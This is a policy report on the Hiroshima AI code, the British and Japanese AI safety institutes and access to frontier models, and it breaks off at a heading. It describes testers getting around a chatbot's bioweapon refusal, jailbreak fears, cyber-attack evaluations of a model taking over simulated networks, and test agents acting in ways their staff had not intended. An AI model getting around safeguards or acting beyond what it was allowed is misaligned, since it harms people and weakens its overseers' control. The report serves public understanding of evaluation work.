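Critics of the code argue that it records what companies were already doing and carries no penalty. Anthropic's conduct supports this criticism. The company published the first version of its main safety policy in September 2023, a month before the G7 adopted the code. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* now lists the code beside that policy as one of several "related commitments". The company could fit the code around its existing policy, whereas California's frontier AI law led it to write a separate compliance framework.

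European law may also have had more influence than the code on what companies say in their Hiroshima reports. In *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?*, Hersey (2025) noted that participants emphasised EU legislation as a source of their approach to AI governance.

Defenders of the process can point to changes inside companies. Several participants told the OECD that filling in the form had clarified who was responsible for what and improved communication between technical staff, lawyers and executives. These accounts are plausible, though they come from companies that chose to take part, and the OECD, which runs the scheme, relayed them. A small company that cannot answer a question about incident response has some reason to start planning for incidents, but a frontier developer with its own safety staff has less to learn from a form that takes an afternoon. Bogen and colleagues suggest getting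 better evidence by asking companies to explain how reporting has changed their practices. Anthropic's first report does not attribute any practice to the code.

A better argument for the code is that it works across different legal systems. A Japanese telephone company, a French start-up and an American frontier developer can all answer the same questions, whatever their national laws require. The code also keeps the United States involved. American companies have filed seven reports in each round, and the US government belongs to the Friends Group, the wider group of countries that support the process. The Trump administration has little reason to object to voluntary reports that nobody enforces. It would probably object to a stricter scheme, so Japan cannot easily strengthen the code without risking American participation.

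### The EU's code of practice

The EU published its own code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Like the Hiroshima code, it is voluntary, but it is tied to a binding law. The AI Act requires providers of these models to document them, respect copyright and, for the most powerful models, manage serious risks. Signing the code is one way for a company to show that it complies with the Act.

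The difference is clearest in the handling of incidents. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), part of an American non-profit's comparison of AI companies, sets out the signatories' duties. They must report a serious incident to the authorities within 2 to 15 days, depending on its severity, and explain what happened, who was harmed and the root cause. They must then send updates every four weeks until they resolve the problem, and submit a final report within 60 days of resolving it. They must keep the records for at least five years. The Hiroshima code has no comparable timetable.

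| | Hiroshima code of conduct | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Legal status | Voluntary, with no law behind it | Voluntary to sign, but tied to binding duties in the AI Act |
| Serious incidents | Developers share information, with no deadline | Signatories report to the authorities within 2 to 15 days |
| Checks | None | The European Commission can demand documents and evaluate models |
| Penalties | None | Fines for breaking the Act |

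Meta refused to sign the EU's code when it came out, and it has not filed a Hiroshima report either. It still has to obey the AI Act in Europe, but staying out of the Hiroshima Process has had no consequences for it. The Commission can also follow up on vague answers. In November it asked OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, a subject on which OpenAI's Hiroshima report had left questions unanswered.

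The EU's code is therefore stronger wherever the AI Act applies. The Hiroshima code is more useful to governments that want common expectations of AI companies but lack the market or the staff to enforce a law like Europe's. Many of the countries Japan has tried to bring into the process since 2024 are in this position.

### The Friends Group and Southeast Asia

Fumio Kishida, then Japan's prime minister, launched the Friends Group in Paris on 2 May 2024. It began with 49 countries and regions, according to *Australia joins Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group*, from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources. By October 2025 it had 57 countries and the European Union, according to *Latest Update on the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group and Partners’ Community* (2025), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. By March 2026 the total had reached 66. The group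 kept growing after Kishida left office in October 2024, so the project did not depend on him. But members only have to support the "spirit" of the process, and need not pass a law or persuade any company to file.

Japan has put particular effort into Southeast Asia. In October 2025 it launched an AI initiative with ASEAN, the region's intergovernmental organisation. In March 2026 it invited AI policy officials from six ASEAN countries and Brazil to Japan, according to *AI Diplomacy* by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

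<br>

The Friends Group met in Tokyo the same week. Cambodia, Indonesia, Laos and Malaysia sent ministers, but only 34 of the 66 members took part (Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, *Outcome of the Second In-Person Meeting of the Hiroshima AI Process*, 2026).

The meeting produced a plan of voluntary projects, which the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group (2026) published. Japan and Singapore are to compare the code with ASEAN's own guide to AI governance, point by point. If this works, a company in the region could see which of its policies already meet the code and would not have to write a second set. Thailand is to hold a workshop with the OECD, Britain and Japan, where Southeast Asian officials can test a set of policy tools and suggest changes. The World Bank and Japan are to run courses on AI skills and infrastructure. Several of these projects focus more on using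 AI than on making it safe, and Japan's foreign ministry states that expanding Japanese AI business is one of its aims.

China is courting the same governments. In July 2026 Cambodia, Indonesia, Laos, Malaysia and Myanmar became founding members of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, a new body based in Shanghai, according to *Five Asean countries join China-led AI group* (Starr, 2026). Four of the five had sent ministers to Tokyo four months earlier. They do not have to choose between the two groups and can take training and investment from both.

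Japan has had less success with Southeast Asian companies. No organisation based there had filed a Hiroshima report by the end of November 2026. Takaichi has meanwhile continued her diplomacy, telling an online meeting hosted by France on 9 November that cyberattacks and loss of control over AI made international cooperation essential, and repeating her plan for a summit in Japan, according to Jiji Press's *Takaichi Seeks Int'l AI Cooperation at France-Hosted Meeting* (2026).

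## The British and Japanese AI safety institutes

The OECD does not check what companies write in their Hiroshima reports, and the companies that signed the Seoul commitments judge their own compliance. To find out what a frontier model can do, a government needs people who can test it and a developer that will let them. Britain set up an institute for this work in November 2023, and Japan followed in February 2024. The British institute now tests unreleased American models. The Japanese institute has mostly produced guides and tools for companies, although the Japanese government wants it to become more like the British one.

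### Britain's AI Security Institute

The AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and has no regulatory role. Narayan (2026) told Parliament in *Artificial intelligence update* that its purpose was to build a scientific understanding of advanced AI, help developers make models safer before release, and give ministers independent evidence.

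Britain's AI Security Institute says it has £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and priority access to over £1.5 billion of public computing facilities. *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (2026), a draft plan from Japan's Cabinet Office for strengthening the Japanese institute, reports that the British institute had over 200 staff in total in September 2025 and was aiming for 300. It lists the American institute as having about 30 staff and a budget of $10 million in 2024. Britain's testing institute is therefore much larger than that of the United States, where most frontier developers have their headquarters.

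Many of the British institute's senior staff came from the companies it works with. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, used to lead the governance team at OpenAI and also advises the prime minister on AI. Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist, and Chris Summerfield, the research director, have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. The drawback is that some of them will be assessing the work of former colleagues, but few people outside the industry know how to do the job.

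Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed Britain's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025, a few days after Britain refused to sign the Paris summit's statement. Government Technology's *New vision set out for AI Security Institute* lists the risks he wanted it to focus on: chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. Japan's Cabinet Office saw this as a move away from the transparency, robustness and reliability of AI models.

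The institute's focus changed less than its new name suggests. The Bletchley summit had already focused on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, so crime was the main addition. The institute still studies alignment (whether a system behaves as its makers intend) and ways to control a system that does not. In July 2025, the British and Canadian institutes announced the Alignment Project, a fund of about £15 million for research on keeping AI in line with human values.

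### What the 2026 Budget pays for

The British government has described its October 2026 Budget as a large investment in AI safety, but testing models is only part of it. The Budget added £500 million, which is also meant to pay for cyber defences that use AI and to make schools, hospitals and councils safer, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). This was on top of £200 million from the previous spending review. A few days before the Budget, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) had listed the main security items:

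- £165 million for biosecurity, of which £100 million is for a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats and £65 million is for surveillance and medical countermeasures
- £120 million for UK AISI, to test new systems, do research and develop technical standards
- £70 million for a centre that will use AI to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure and the wider economy
- £60 million for a National Cyber Shield, which will use AI agents in cyber defence.

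These come to £415 million. If the £500 million includes all four, £85 million is left, presumably for the schools, hospitals and councils. UK AISI's share is just under a quarter of the total, but nearly twice the institute's existing annual budget. *Budget 2026* (Koopman, 2026) gave a figure of more than £700 million, but this includes support for British technology companies.

OpenAI and Anthropic will also give the new biosecurity laboratory up to £200 million in credits for using their models, twice what the Treasury is spending on it. The credits are not for UK AISI, but the government will be accepting a large gift from two companies whose models the institute evaluates.

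### Japan's AI Safety Institute

The secretariat of Japan's institute (Japan AISI) is part of the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body that answers to the economy ministry and the Digital Agency. The institute is not a separate agency. Twelve ministries and agencies and five research or technical bodies take part in its work, according to the institute's introduction, *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）について* (2026). Its director, Akiko Murakami, is also an executive at the insurance group Sompo.

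The Japan AI Safety Institute's *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026) compares Japan's arrangement with Britain's. Britain put policy and technical decisions together in one ministry. In Japan, the Cabinet Office and the ministries decide policy and direct the institute, which then develops standards and testing methods. This should keep the whole government involved, but it also means that an organisation of about 30 people has to answer to many government bodies.

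Japan's AI Safety Institute has spent most of its time helping Japanese companies use AI safely. It has published guides on what to evaluate and on red teaming, and a handbook on responding to AI incidents. In September 2025 it released a free testing tool, with its source code and data, for companies that found the guides hard to put into practice. It defines AI safety broadly, to include fairness, privacy and transparency as well as security. This work suits a country that mostly uses models built elsewhere, but the government learns little from it about what the next frontier model will be able to do.

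In its April 2026 plan, the Cabinet Office said that Japan's AI safety institute, unlike its foreign counterparts, could not build its own evaluation tools or carry out its own evaluations. The institute relied on national research bodies and contractors such as NEC for technical work, which it then released under its own name. It did not check models for hidden backdoors or for attempts to steer users' beliefs. The Cabinet Office blamed a shortage of money and staff. *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）の抜本的機能強化の推進* (2026), the economy ministry's plan for new tools and benchmarks, gave the same reasons.

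In December 2025 a committee of Japan's ruling Liberal Democratic Party proposed using UK AISI as the benchmark for Japan AISI's staff and organisation. It wanted developers around the world to ask Japan AISI to evaluate their frontier models before release, and the institute to pay experts more than civil servants earn. Takaichi told ministers that month to aim for a staff of 200, "on a par with Britain".

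A supplementary budget quickly provided Japan's institute with ¥8.8 billion (about £44 million at the exchange rate Japan's Cabinet Office uses), up from ¥380 million in the previous year's. The money is funding tests of Japanese-language output, safety guidelines for AI agents, research on robots that work alongside people, and preparations for testing frontier models before release. This funding is not permanent, and in April the Cabinet Office was still considering how to give the institute a stable income.

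Expanding the staff will take longer. Under the April plan, the institute would grow from about 30 people to 60 in fiscal 2026 and 100 by fiscal 2028, half of Takaichi's target. Ministries were being asked to lend it 13 officials, three of them to work on AI security and national security.

When Takaichi promised in July 2026 to strengthen the institute, she also said that the government would review the AI Promotion Act and related rules so that it could evaluate high-performance AI, according to the Prime Minister's Office of Japan. The Cabinet approved its second AI Basic Plan on 14 July, according to MLex's *Japan adopts second AI Basic Plan, targets agentic AI and sovereignty* (2026). The Cabinet Office's *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026) has a section titled "Leading AI Governance". An outline from the Prime Minister's Office lists strengthening the institute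 under that heading, along with cooperation with Southeast Asia and a future summit in Japan.

The two institutes compare as follows:

| | UK AISI | Japan AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Founded | November 2023 | February 2024 |
| Status | Part of a government department | Secretariat inside a public agency, with 12 ministries and agencies involved |
| Staff | More than 200 in September 2025 | About 30 in April 2026 |
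| Planned staff | 300 | 60 in fiscal 2026, 100 by fiscal 2028, eventually 200 |
| Money | £66 million a year, with £120 million more announced in October 2026 | ¥8.8 billion (about £44 million) from a supplementary budget |
| Compute | Priority access to over £1.5 billion of public facilities | Preparing its own test facilities |
| Access to models | Early access under agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and others | Agreement with Anthropic to share information and develop tests |

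The Cabinet Office wants companies and researchers to help write the tests, as in Singapore and Canada, while the government learns to run them itself, as in Britain. Japan AISI would also give technical advice on any rules that prove necessary. In May 2026 Murakami presented JAI-Trust, a project to build safety and security benchmarks for generative AI in Japan, in *AISIの活動紹介* (村上, 2026).

### How a pre-deployment evaluation works

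A pre-deployment evaluation tests a model for dangerous abilities or unsafe behaviour before its release. The evaluator first needs an agreement with the developer, because the developer has the only copy of the model. UK AISI has agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies, according to ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*.

The terms of such agreements vary. Japan AISI signed a memorandum with Anthropic on 29 October 2025. According to the Cabinet Office, the two agreed mainly to share information and good practice on evaluation, develop tools and benchmarks for measuring a model's abilities and risks, and exchange views on where the technology is going. Such an agreement starts a working relationship but does not necessarily give the institute access to an unreleased model.

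The next stage is access to the model. UK AISI calls its access "privileged" because it learns about a company's development methods as well as using the model. If testers receive a model only a few days before release, they can report a problem, but the developer will have little time to fix it. Testers also need to know which version they have, because developers keep training their models and a later version may be more capable.

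The testers then set tasks. Some measure what a model can do, such as how far it gets in a simulated cyberattack. Others measure how well its safeguards stop people from misusing it. In May 2026 a reporter watched four UK AISI experts try to get instructions for making a biological weapon from a chatbot. When it refused, they used their own algorithm to try to get around the refusal, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times article. A model can raise concern on one kind of test but not the other.

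Models' answers vary from one attempt to the next, so testers repeat each task and report an average. They must also decide how much computing power a model may use on each attempt, because many models do better when they work longer. UK AISI publishes Inspect, the software it uses for many of its tests, so that other researchers can run similar ones.

Finally, the institute reports its findings to the developer and the British government, shares some with allied governments, and publishes some. The developer can then improve the safeguards, restrict who may use the model, delay its release, or release it unchanged. In October 2026 Narayan asked companies not to release systems whose risks they could not control, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). He had to ask because neither he nor the institute could order them to hold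 a model back. Whether governments should have the power to compel testing is a question for domestic law.

### The evaluation of Claude Mythos

UK AISI's best-known evaluation is of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 and described as too powerful for general release. People disagreed about how dangerous the model was, and a company has reasons to exaggerate what its product can do. UK AISI had early access to the model. It had also been running the same cyber tests since 2023, so it could compare Mythos directly with older models, as the law firm Stephenson Harwood's *That Mythos moment* points out.

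The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes the two types of test the institute used. The first consisted of "capture the flag" challenges, a standard computer security exercise in which the model has to find and exploit a weakness in a target system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. The challenges ranged from tasks for non-experts to tasks for experts. No model could complete the expert tasks before April 2025, but Mythos succeeded 73 percent of the time.

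Each of those challenges tests a skill in isolation, but a real attack involves many steps on many machines, so the institute built simulated networks for the second type of test. One, called "The Last Ones", imitates a company's network and requires 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking it over completely. The institute estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours.

Mythos was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. On average it completed 22 of the 32 steps, while the next best model, Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. With only 10 attempts, a standard statistical calculation shows that the true success rate could be anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent. But one success was enough to show that the model could carry out the whole attack without help.

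Mythos failed the other simulation, "Cooling Tower", which represents an attack on industrial equipment. The institute warned against taking much comfort from this, because the model got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network and never properly reached the industrial part.

The tests may also have made Mythos look more dangerous than it was. The simulated networks had no defenders watching them and lacked security tools that many real companies use, and the model was not penalized for steps that would have set off an alarm. The testers had also told it to attack and given it access to the network. The institute concluded that Mythos could at least attack small, weakly defended company systems once it was inside the network, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

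The tests may also have understated Mythos's abilities. The institute capped each attempt at 100 million tokens, the small units of text that a model processes, and Mythos was still improving as it approached that limit. An attacker who could pay for more tokens might have got further.

The results soon went out of date. In May the institute tested a newer version of Mythos, which completed "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10, according to *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026). With so few attempts, the improvement on "The Last Ones" could partly be luck, but no model had completed "Cooling Tower" before.

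The institute has also revised its estimate of how fast models' cyber abilities are improving. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of the cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that the institute had cut this to 4.7 months by February 2026. At the first rate, the tasks become nearly three times as long in a year, and at the second nearly six times. Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded even the faster trend, and it was unclear whether they had started a new trend or made a single jump.

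These findings are useful to a government and would have been hard to establish from Anthropic's word alone. The institute used them to urge organisations to install security updates, control access to their systems and keep proper logs, and it planned harder tests with active defences. It did not say that its findings had changed how Anthropic released Mythos. The company had called the model too powerful for general release before the institute published anything, although the testers may have influenced the company in private.

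### The institutes' network

No single institute can test every model in every language, and developers would not want to go through different tests in each country. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in November 2024, at the invitation of the United States. It has ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. China is not a member, so the network cannot directly agree on tests with the country that makes the main rival models.

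At a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the network's members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain and the United States had already dropped "safety" from their own institutes' names. The new name may have made membership easier for the Trump administration to accept, and it describes technical work that was already under way. Britain now coordinates the network, so it has survived a change of government in the United States, which started it.

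The members have run joint tests to see whether they get comparable results. Singapore's institute led the second exercise, in which participants tested two models with freely available weights in ten languages, including English, French, Japanese, Malay, Telugu and Kiswahili. They translated more than 6,000 prompts about privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property, and attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. A language model and human reviewers both graded the answers.

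The safeguards worked better in some languages and on some subjects than on others, so a model that passes its tests in English may still need testing in Japanese. The automatic grader sometimes disagreed with the human reviewers, so a country that relied on it alone could get a misleading result. The participants concluded that translations needed to suit the local culture and that reviewers needed clearer instructions.

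A third exercise dealt with AI agents. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the work on cybersecurity. The aim was more to learn how to test agents than to score particular models. The network released reports on both exercises in Vancouver in July 2025.

Japan has contributed more to the network than the size of its institute would suggest. According to the Cabinet Office, it leads the network's work on joint testing. It has given other members Japanese-language test data created by the National Institute of Informatics and introduced them to its free testing tool. In January 2026 it held a forum in Hiroshima on trustworthy AI and the institutes' work. Japan is well suited to work on language, since American developers have less reason to examine their models' Japanese as closely as their English. But one adviser on the Cabinet Office's plan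 worried that Japan had nowhere to discuss what position to take internationally.

In February 2026 the network published a document on what its members agreed about evaluation and which questions were still open. Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, said in April that at the network's next meeting, in July, Britain would go further and publish best practice on evaluating AI models. Narayan's account of the institute's work in September does not mention such a document. On 30 November the Prime Minister's Office announced that UK AISI would publish details of new international standards, for discussion, before the G20 meeting in Miami in December.

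Britain and Japan also agreed in June to strengthen cooperation between their institutes through the network, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *UK-Japan Frontier Technology Partnership* (2026). Both could gain, because Japan needs experience testing frontier models and Britain needs partners who will use its methods.

### Does expertise bring influence?

Britain has bet that other governments and AI companies will listen to it if it understands frontier AI better than other governments do. There is good evidence that other governments are interested. Kendall said that many countries wanted to learn from UK AISI after the Mythos evaluation, while some were also trying to get access to the model themselves. She has an interest in promoting her own institute, but Japan has clearly adopted a British idea, which supports her claim. Takaichi's target of 200 staff and her party's proposals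 both used the British institute as their benchmark, and her government has started to fund the expansion.

Some of this demand is a response to the models themselves and would exist without Britain. Jiji Press' *Japan to Enhance Global Cooperation on AI Risks* (2026) reports that Japan's draft of its new Basic Plan in June proposed closer cooperation with foreign agencies and AI developers, partly because of the risk of cyberattacks using models like Mythos. Still, a government alarmed by a new model needs advice, and Britain had a team ready to give it.

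Developers' cooperation is harder to interpret. Most of the large companies were slow to give the institute early access to their models after Bletchley, but by 2026 Anthropic was letting it test a model that was not available to the public. Companies benefit from this because outside experts may notice dangers their own staff missed, and because independent tests are more believable than a company's own claims. The institute says that its access allows it to support developers' decisions about safety. That would be real influence, but the claim would be more convincing with an example of a developer that delayed or changed a release as a result.

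A company may also sign an agreement for reasons unrelated to an institute's expertise. Anthropic signed its memorandum with Japan AISI when the institute could not yet evaluate a model by itself. On the same day, Anthropic's chief executive met Takaichi, who thanked the company for working with the government and start-ups and said she hoped for more investment in Japan. The agreement gave Anthropic good relations with the government of a large market. Britain's early access to models is better evidence that companies respect its testers, but Britain is also a customer and a place to invest.

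Sceptics point out that all this depends on the companies' goodwill. A developer can refuse access, provide it late or offer only one version of a model, and it decides how much to tell the institute about its unreleased models and internal research. If the institute finds a serious danger, it cannot block the release. An institute in this position might also soften its criticism of a developer for fear of losing access, although there is no public evidence that UK AISI has done so.

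Supporters of the institute can reasonably answer the first two points. Voluntary access let Britain start testing within months, whereas a law would have taken years and might have produced less cooperation. The institute can also be useful without blocking a model, because its findings can help cybersecurity agencies, hospitals, banks and other governments prepare for a new danger whether or not the developer delays the model. The Mythos results were useful in this way. A developer that ignored a published warning would also find it harder to claim ignorance after an accident.

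The answer is weaker on disclosure. Anthropic did not control the results of the Mythos tests, because the institute chose the tests and published the model's failures as well as its successes. But tests of a model that a company has handed over cannot reveal what it has kept back. This matters most if developers use their best models internally, for example to do AI research, long before releasing them. In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, the institute's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), wrote about the growing risks. On 30 November, after the letter, the prime minister asked the companies to be open about what they knew and offered them independent evaluation by the institute, but they remain free to refuse both. He also offered the institute's expertise to other countries.

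The American government may also have a say in Britain's access to AI models. In October the Cabinet Office announced that UK AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models "following work with leading AI developers and the US Government". It did not explain the American role. The Americans may only have shared technical work, but if UK AISI now needs their approval as well as the companies', its expertise alone will not be enough to get access.

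The institute's reputation also suffered in the summer of 2026, when AI agents in one of its own tests acted in ways its staff had not intended, as had happened at OpenAI and Anthropic. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access. It stopped the relevant work, investigated and published the results, and it now limits internet access and monitors its tests as they happen. Narayan told Parliament that known security measures and thorough monitoring would almost certainly have prevented all the incidents. That is embarrassing for a body that advises others on controlling AI, but the institute reported its mistake openly, as Britain would like developers to do.

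UK AISI's influence is clearest within the British government. Burnham has cited its advice in explaining why he wants an international agreement, and successive ministers have kept it going since Sunak left office. Japan's institute has not had the chance to show similar influence. The Japanese government has promised it money and staff, and possibly a legal basis for evaluating powerful models, which UK AISI still lacks.

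## Dependence on American models and computing power

Anthropic let Britain's AI Security Institute test Claude Mythos in April 2026. Many banks, utilities and cybersecurity agencies also wanted the model, so they could find weaknesses in their own systems before attackers did. Over the next five months they learned how much their access depended on the American government.

### Who got Claude Mythos

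Anthropic first gave Mythos to about 50 organisations, including the American bank JPMorgan, through Project Glasswing, a scheme to find and fix flaws in important software. UK AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive Mythos for safety testing, according to The Star.

Anthropic soon wanted to widen Mythos access to 120 companies. The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the White House opposed the plan on the grounds that Anthropic lacked the compute. In Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026), the company replied that compute was "not a constraint" and that it was still talking to the government about bringing in others. Washington had announced no formal order at that point, but Anthropic did not expand the scheme until June.

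Japan's three largest banks sought access to Anthropic's Mythos model through the US Treasury. On 12 May their officials met the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who was visiting Japan. The American side indicated that it would look favourably on their request, which the Japanese government supported, according to *Japan Megabanks Seek Access to Mythos AI Model*. Reuters' *Japan megabanks to gain access to Anthropic's Mythos in about two weeks* (2026) gave the expected timing, but access took three weeks.

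Japan's finance minister, Satsuki Katayama (2026), in *Press Conference by KATAYAMA Satsuki*, announced on 2 June that the Japanese government and some financial institutions now had access. She thanked Bessent for honouring a commitment between the two finance ministries. She said the banks' terms were a matter for private contracts and that the Japanese government had paid nothing. She also said that Anthropic was a private company in principle, but that government was "taking a leading role".

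The same day, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 new participants in more than 15 countries. Each had to meet the company's security requirements before getting the model. Many ran critical infrastructure or maintained software that others relied on, and Anthropic estimated that, for most participants, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* repeats the Financial Times' incomplete list of 14 countries in the new group, which included Japan, Canada, France and Germany but not Britain.

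The EU waited longer for access to Anthropic's Mythos, despite pressing harder for it. Euro-area finance ministers and the European Central Bank had demanded access for weeks, The Next Web reported, before Anthropic offered it to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported the offer on 1 June, but ENISA did not begin testing until September.

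| Organisation | Access to a Mythos model | Purpose or route |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | April 2026 | Safety testing, by agreement with Anthropic |
| Japan's government and some financial institutions | By 2 June 2026 | Cyber defence, after talks with the US Treasury |
| Canadian Centre for Cyber Security | June 2026 | Defence of government services and infrastructure |
| ENISA | Offered around 1 June, testing from September 2026 | Cyber defence, after weeks of pressure from the EU |
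| Large British banks | None by mid-July 2026 | Waiting for Anthropic and the US government |

The Canadian entry comes from BetaKit's *Canadian government gains access to Anthropic’s powerful Mythos model*, and the British one comes from Seers in *UK banks' lack of Mythos access a wake-up call*.

### The June shutdown

On 12 June, ten days after the expansion, the US government sent Anthropic an export control directive that barred all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, from two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fable 5 was on general release, with safeguards meant to block dangerous cyber work. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, as Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) explains.

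Officials feared that users could "jailbreak" Fable 5, meaning get around its safeguards, and reach the stronger cyber abilities of Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) disputed this, saying the technique had found only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find. Before the launch, UK AISI, the US government and private testers had spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable's safeguards. This work gave Britain no evident say in the decision to withdraw the model.

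Both allies complained. Katayama asked Washington for an explanation, according to EFE's *Japón pide explicaciones a EE.UU. por restricciones de uso de la IA* (2026). Keir Starmer, then Britain's prime minister, sought an exemption. Koopman's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* (2026) reports that a source told the Telegraph there was "zero chance" of an exemption, and that officials expected any relaxation to apply to all countries.

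US organisations got access first. On 26 June the US government let more than 100 trusted US companies and institutions use Mythos 5, according to The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (2026). Four days later it lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July. Foreign access to Mythos 5 remained limited. In mid-July Anthropic told Reuters that it had begun giving the model to organisations abroad but was still coordinating with the US government on the rest.

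A quarrel between Anthropic and the Trump administration may explain part of this. The company had refused to let the military use its models without conditions, which gave officials less reason to favour it. But DW reports that OpenAI was also asked to restrict its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, so the problem went beyond one company. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* suggests that the June directive could be an early sign of governments treating frontier models as security assets.

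### Britain's position and Japan's

Britain was ahead of Japan in evaluating Mythos but behind it in using the model for defence. In late May Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, said that Anthropic was willing to let British banks try the model but that access was "caught up in the process with the US administration", according to iTnews' *UK banks still lack access to Mythos AI model*. Harriet Rees, the British government's adviser on AI in banking, told Seers that by July very few banks in Britain had the model, most of them the British operations of American lenders.

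Japan's request had some practical advantages. Katayama could put it directly to Bessent and argue that banks were among the first at risk because of the many instant transactions between the two countries. Japan also asked for access for other critical sectors. Britain had more disputes with Washington over technology. It had kept its digital services tax, and its ban on social media for under-16s drew a warning from the US Embassy. Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026) argues that relying on closeness to the US "looks less sensible with every passing day". But there is no public evidence that these disputes delayed access for British banks.

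It is unclear how much the delay mattered. By June the first Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, so the model was clearly useful to those who had it. But some security experts thought the fears about Mythos were overstated, and British banks had an alternative. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI offers UK’s biggest banks access to its GPT-5.5 cybersecurity model* (2026), relaying the BBC, reports that NatWest and Santander were already using OpenAI's model, which Katayama described as having comparable capabilities. The banks could therefore turn to another American company, but they had no equally established British one.

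Britain's better position on testing then looked less secure. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without first giving it to UK AISI, although comparable American organisations had access, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. The company gave no public reason. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute called it "just the start of what is to come", while the British government pointed out that UK AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release the previous week. Later evidence favours the government's calmer view, since UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, from December, includes results for a pre-release version of the next model, Mythos 5.2. But neither Britain nor anyone else outside the US could have insisted on that access.

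### Compute, developers and markets

Britain and Japan cannot easily replace Mythos with a model of their own, because they control little of the compute needed to build one. Liz Kendall, then Britain's technology secretary, said in an April speech in London, *Rebuilding Britain for the new world*, that five American companies held about 70 percent of the world's AI compute (Kendall, 2026). Their share had been roughly 60 percent a year earlier, according to TechRepublic's *UK Government Announces Plans to Grow National AI Infrastructure*.

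Her figure is based on who controls the computers, wherever they are. An Amazon data centre near London counts towards it, even though British companies can rent its computers. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) gives shares by location. In its dataset, the United States had about 75 percent of the computing performance, China had about 15 percent, and all other countries shared the remaining 10 percent. These shares are approximate because the dataset covered only a fraction of the world's AI computers.

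| | Share of AI supercomputing, early 2025 | A leading public machine, end of 2025 | Leading developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | About 75% | El Capitan, about 44,000 AMD processors | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI |
| China | About 15% | No comparable official figures | DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI, Zhipu AI |
| EU | Within the remaining 10% | JUPITER, about 24,000 Nvidia chips | Mistral AI |
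| Britain | Within the remaining 10% | Isambard-AI, 5,448 Nvidia chips | Google DeepMind, owned by Google |
| Japan | Within the remaining 10% | ABCI 3.0, 6,128 Nvidia chips | Sakana AI, Preferred Networks, SoftBank |

The number of chips is only a rough guide to a machine's power, since newer chips do more work. El Capitan also mainly serves America's nuclear weapons programme. But the British, Japanese and European machines all depend on one American supplier, Nvidia.

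The UK government's sector study put the revenue of Britain's AI companies at £23.9 billion in 2024. Japan's communications ministry, using estimates from the research firm IDC, put spending on AI systems in Japan at about ¥1.3 trillion that year, or roughly $9 billion. These figures do not show which market is larger, because the first measures company revenue and the second measures customer spending.

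Private investors put nearly $286 billion into American AI in 2025 and $12.4 billion into Chinese AI, according to Stanford University estimates cited by Brookings. The Chinese figure leaves out much of the money that the state directs.

### A worked example

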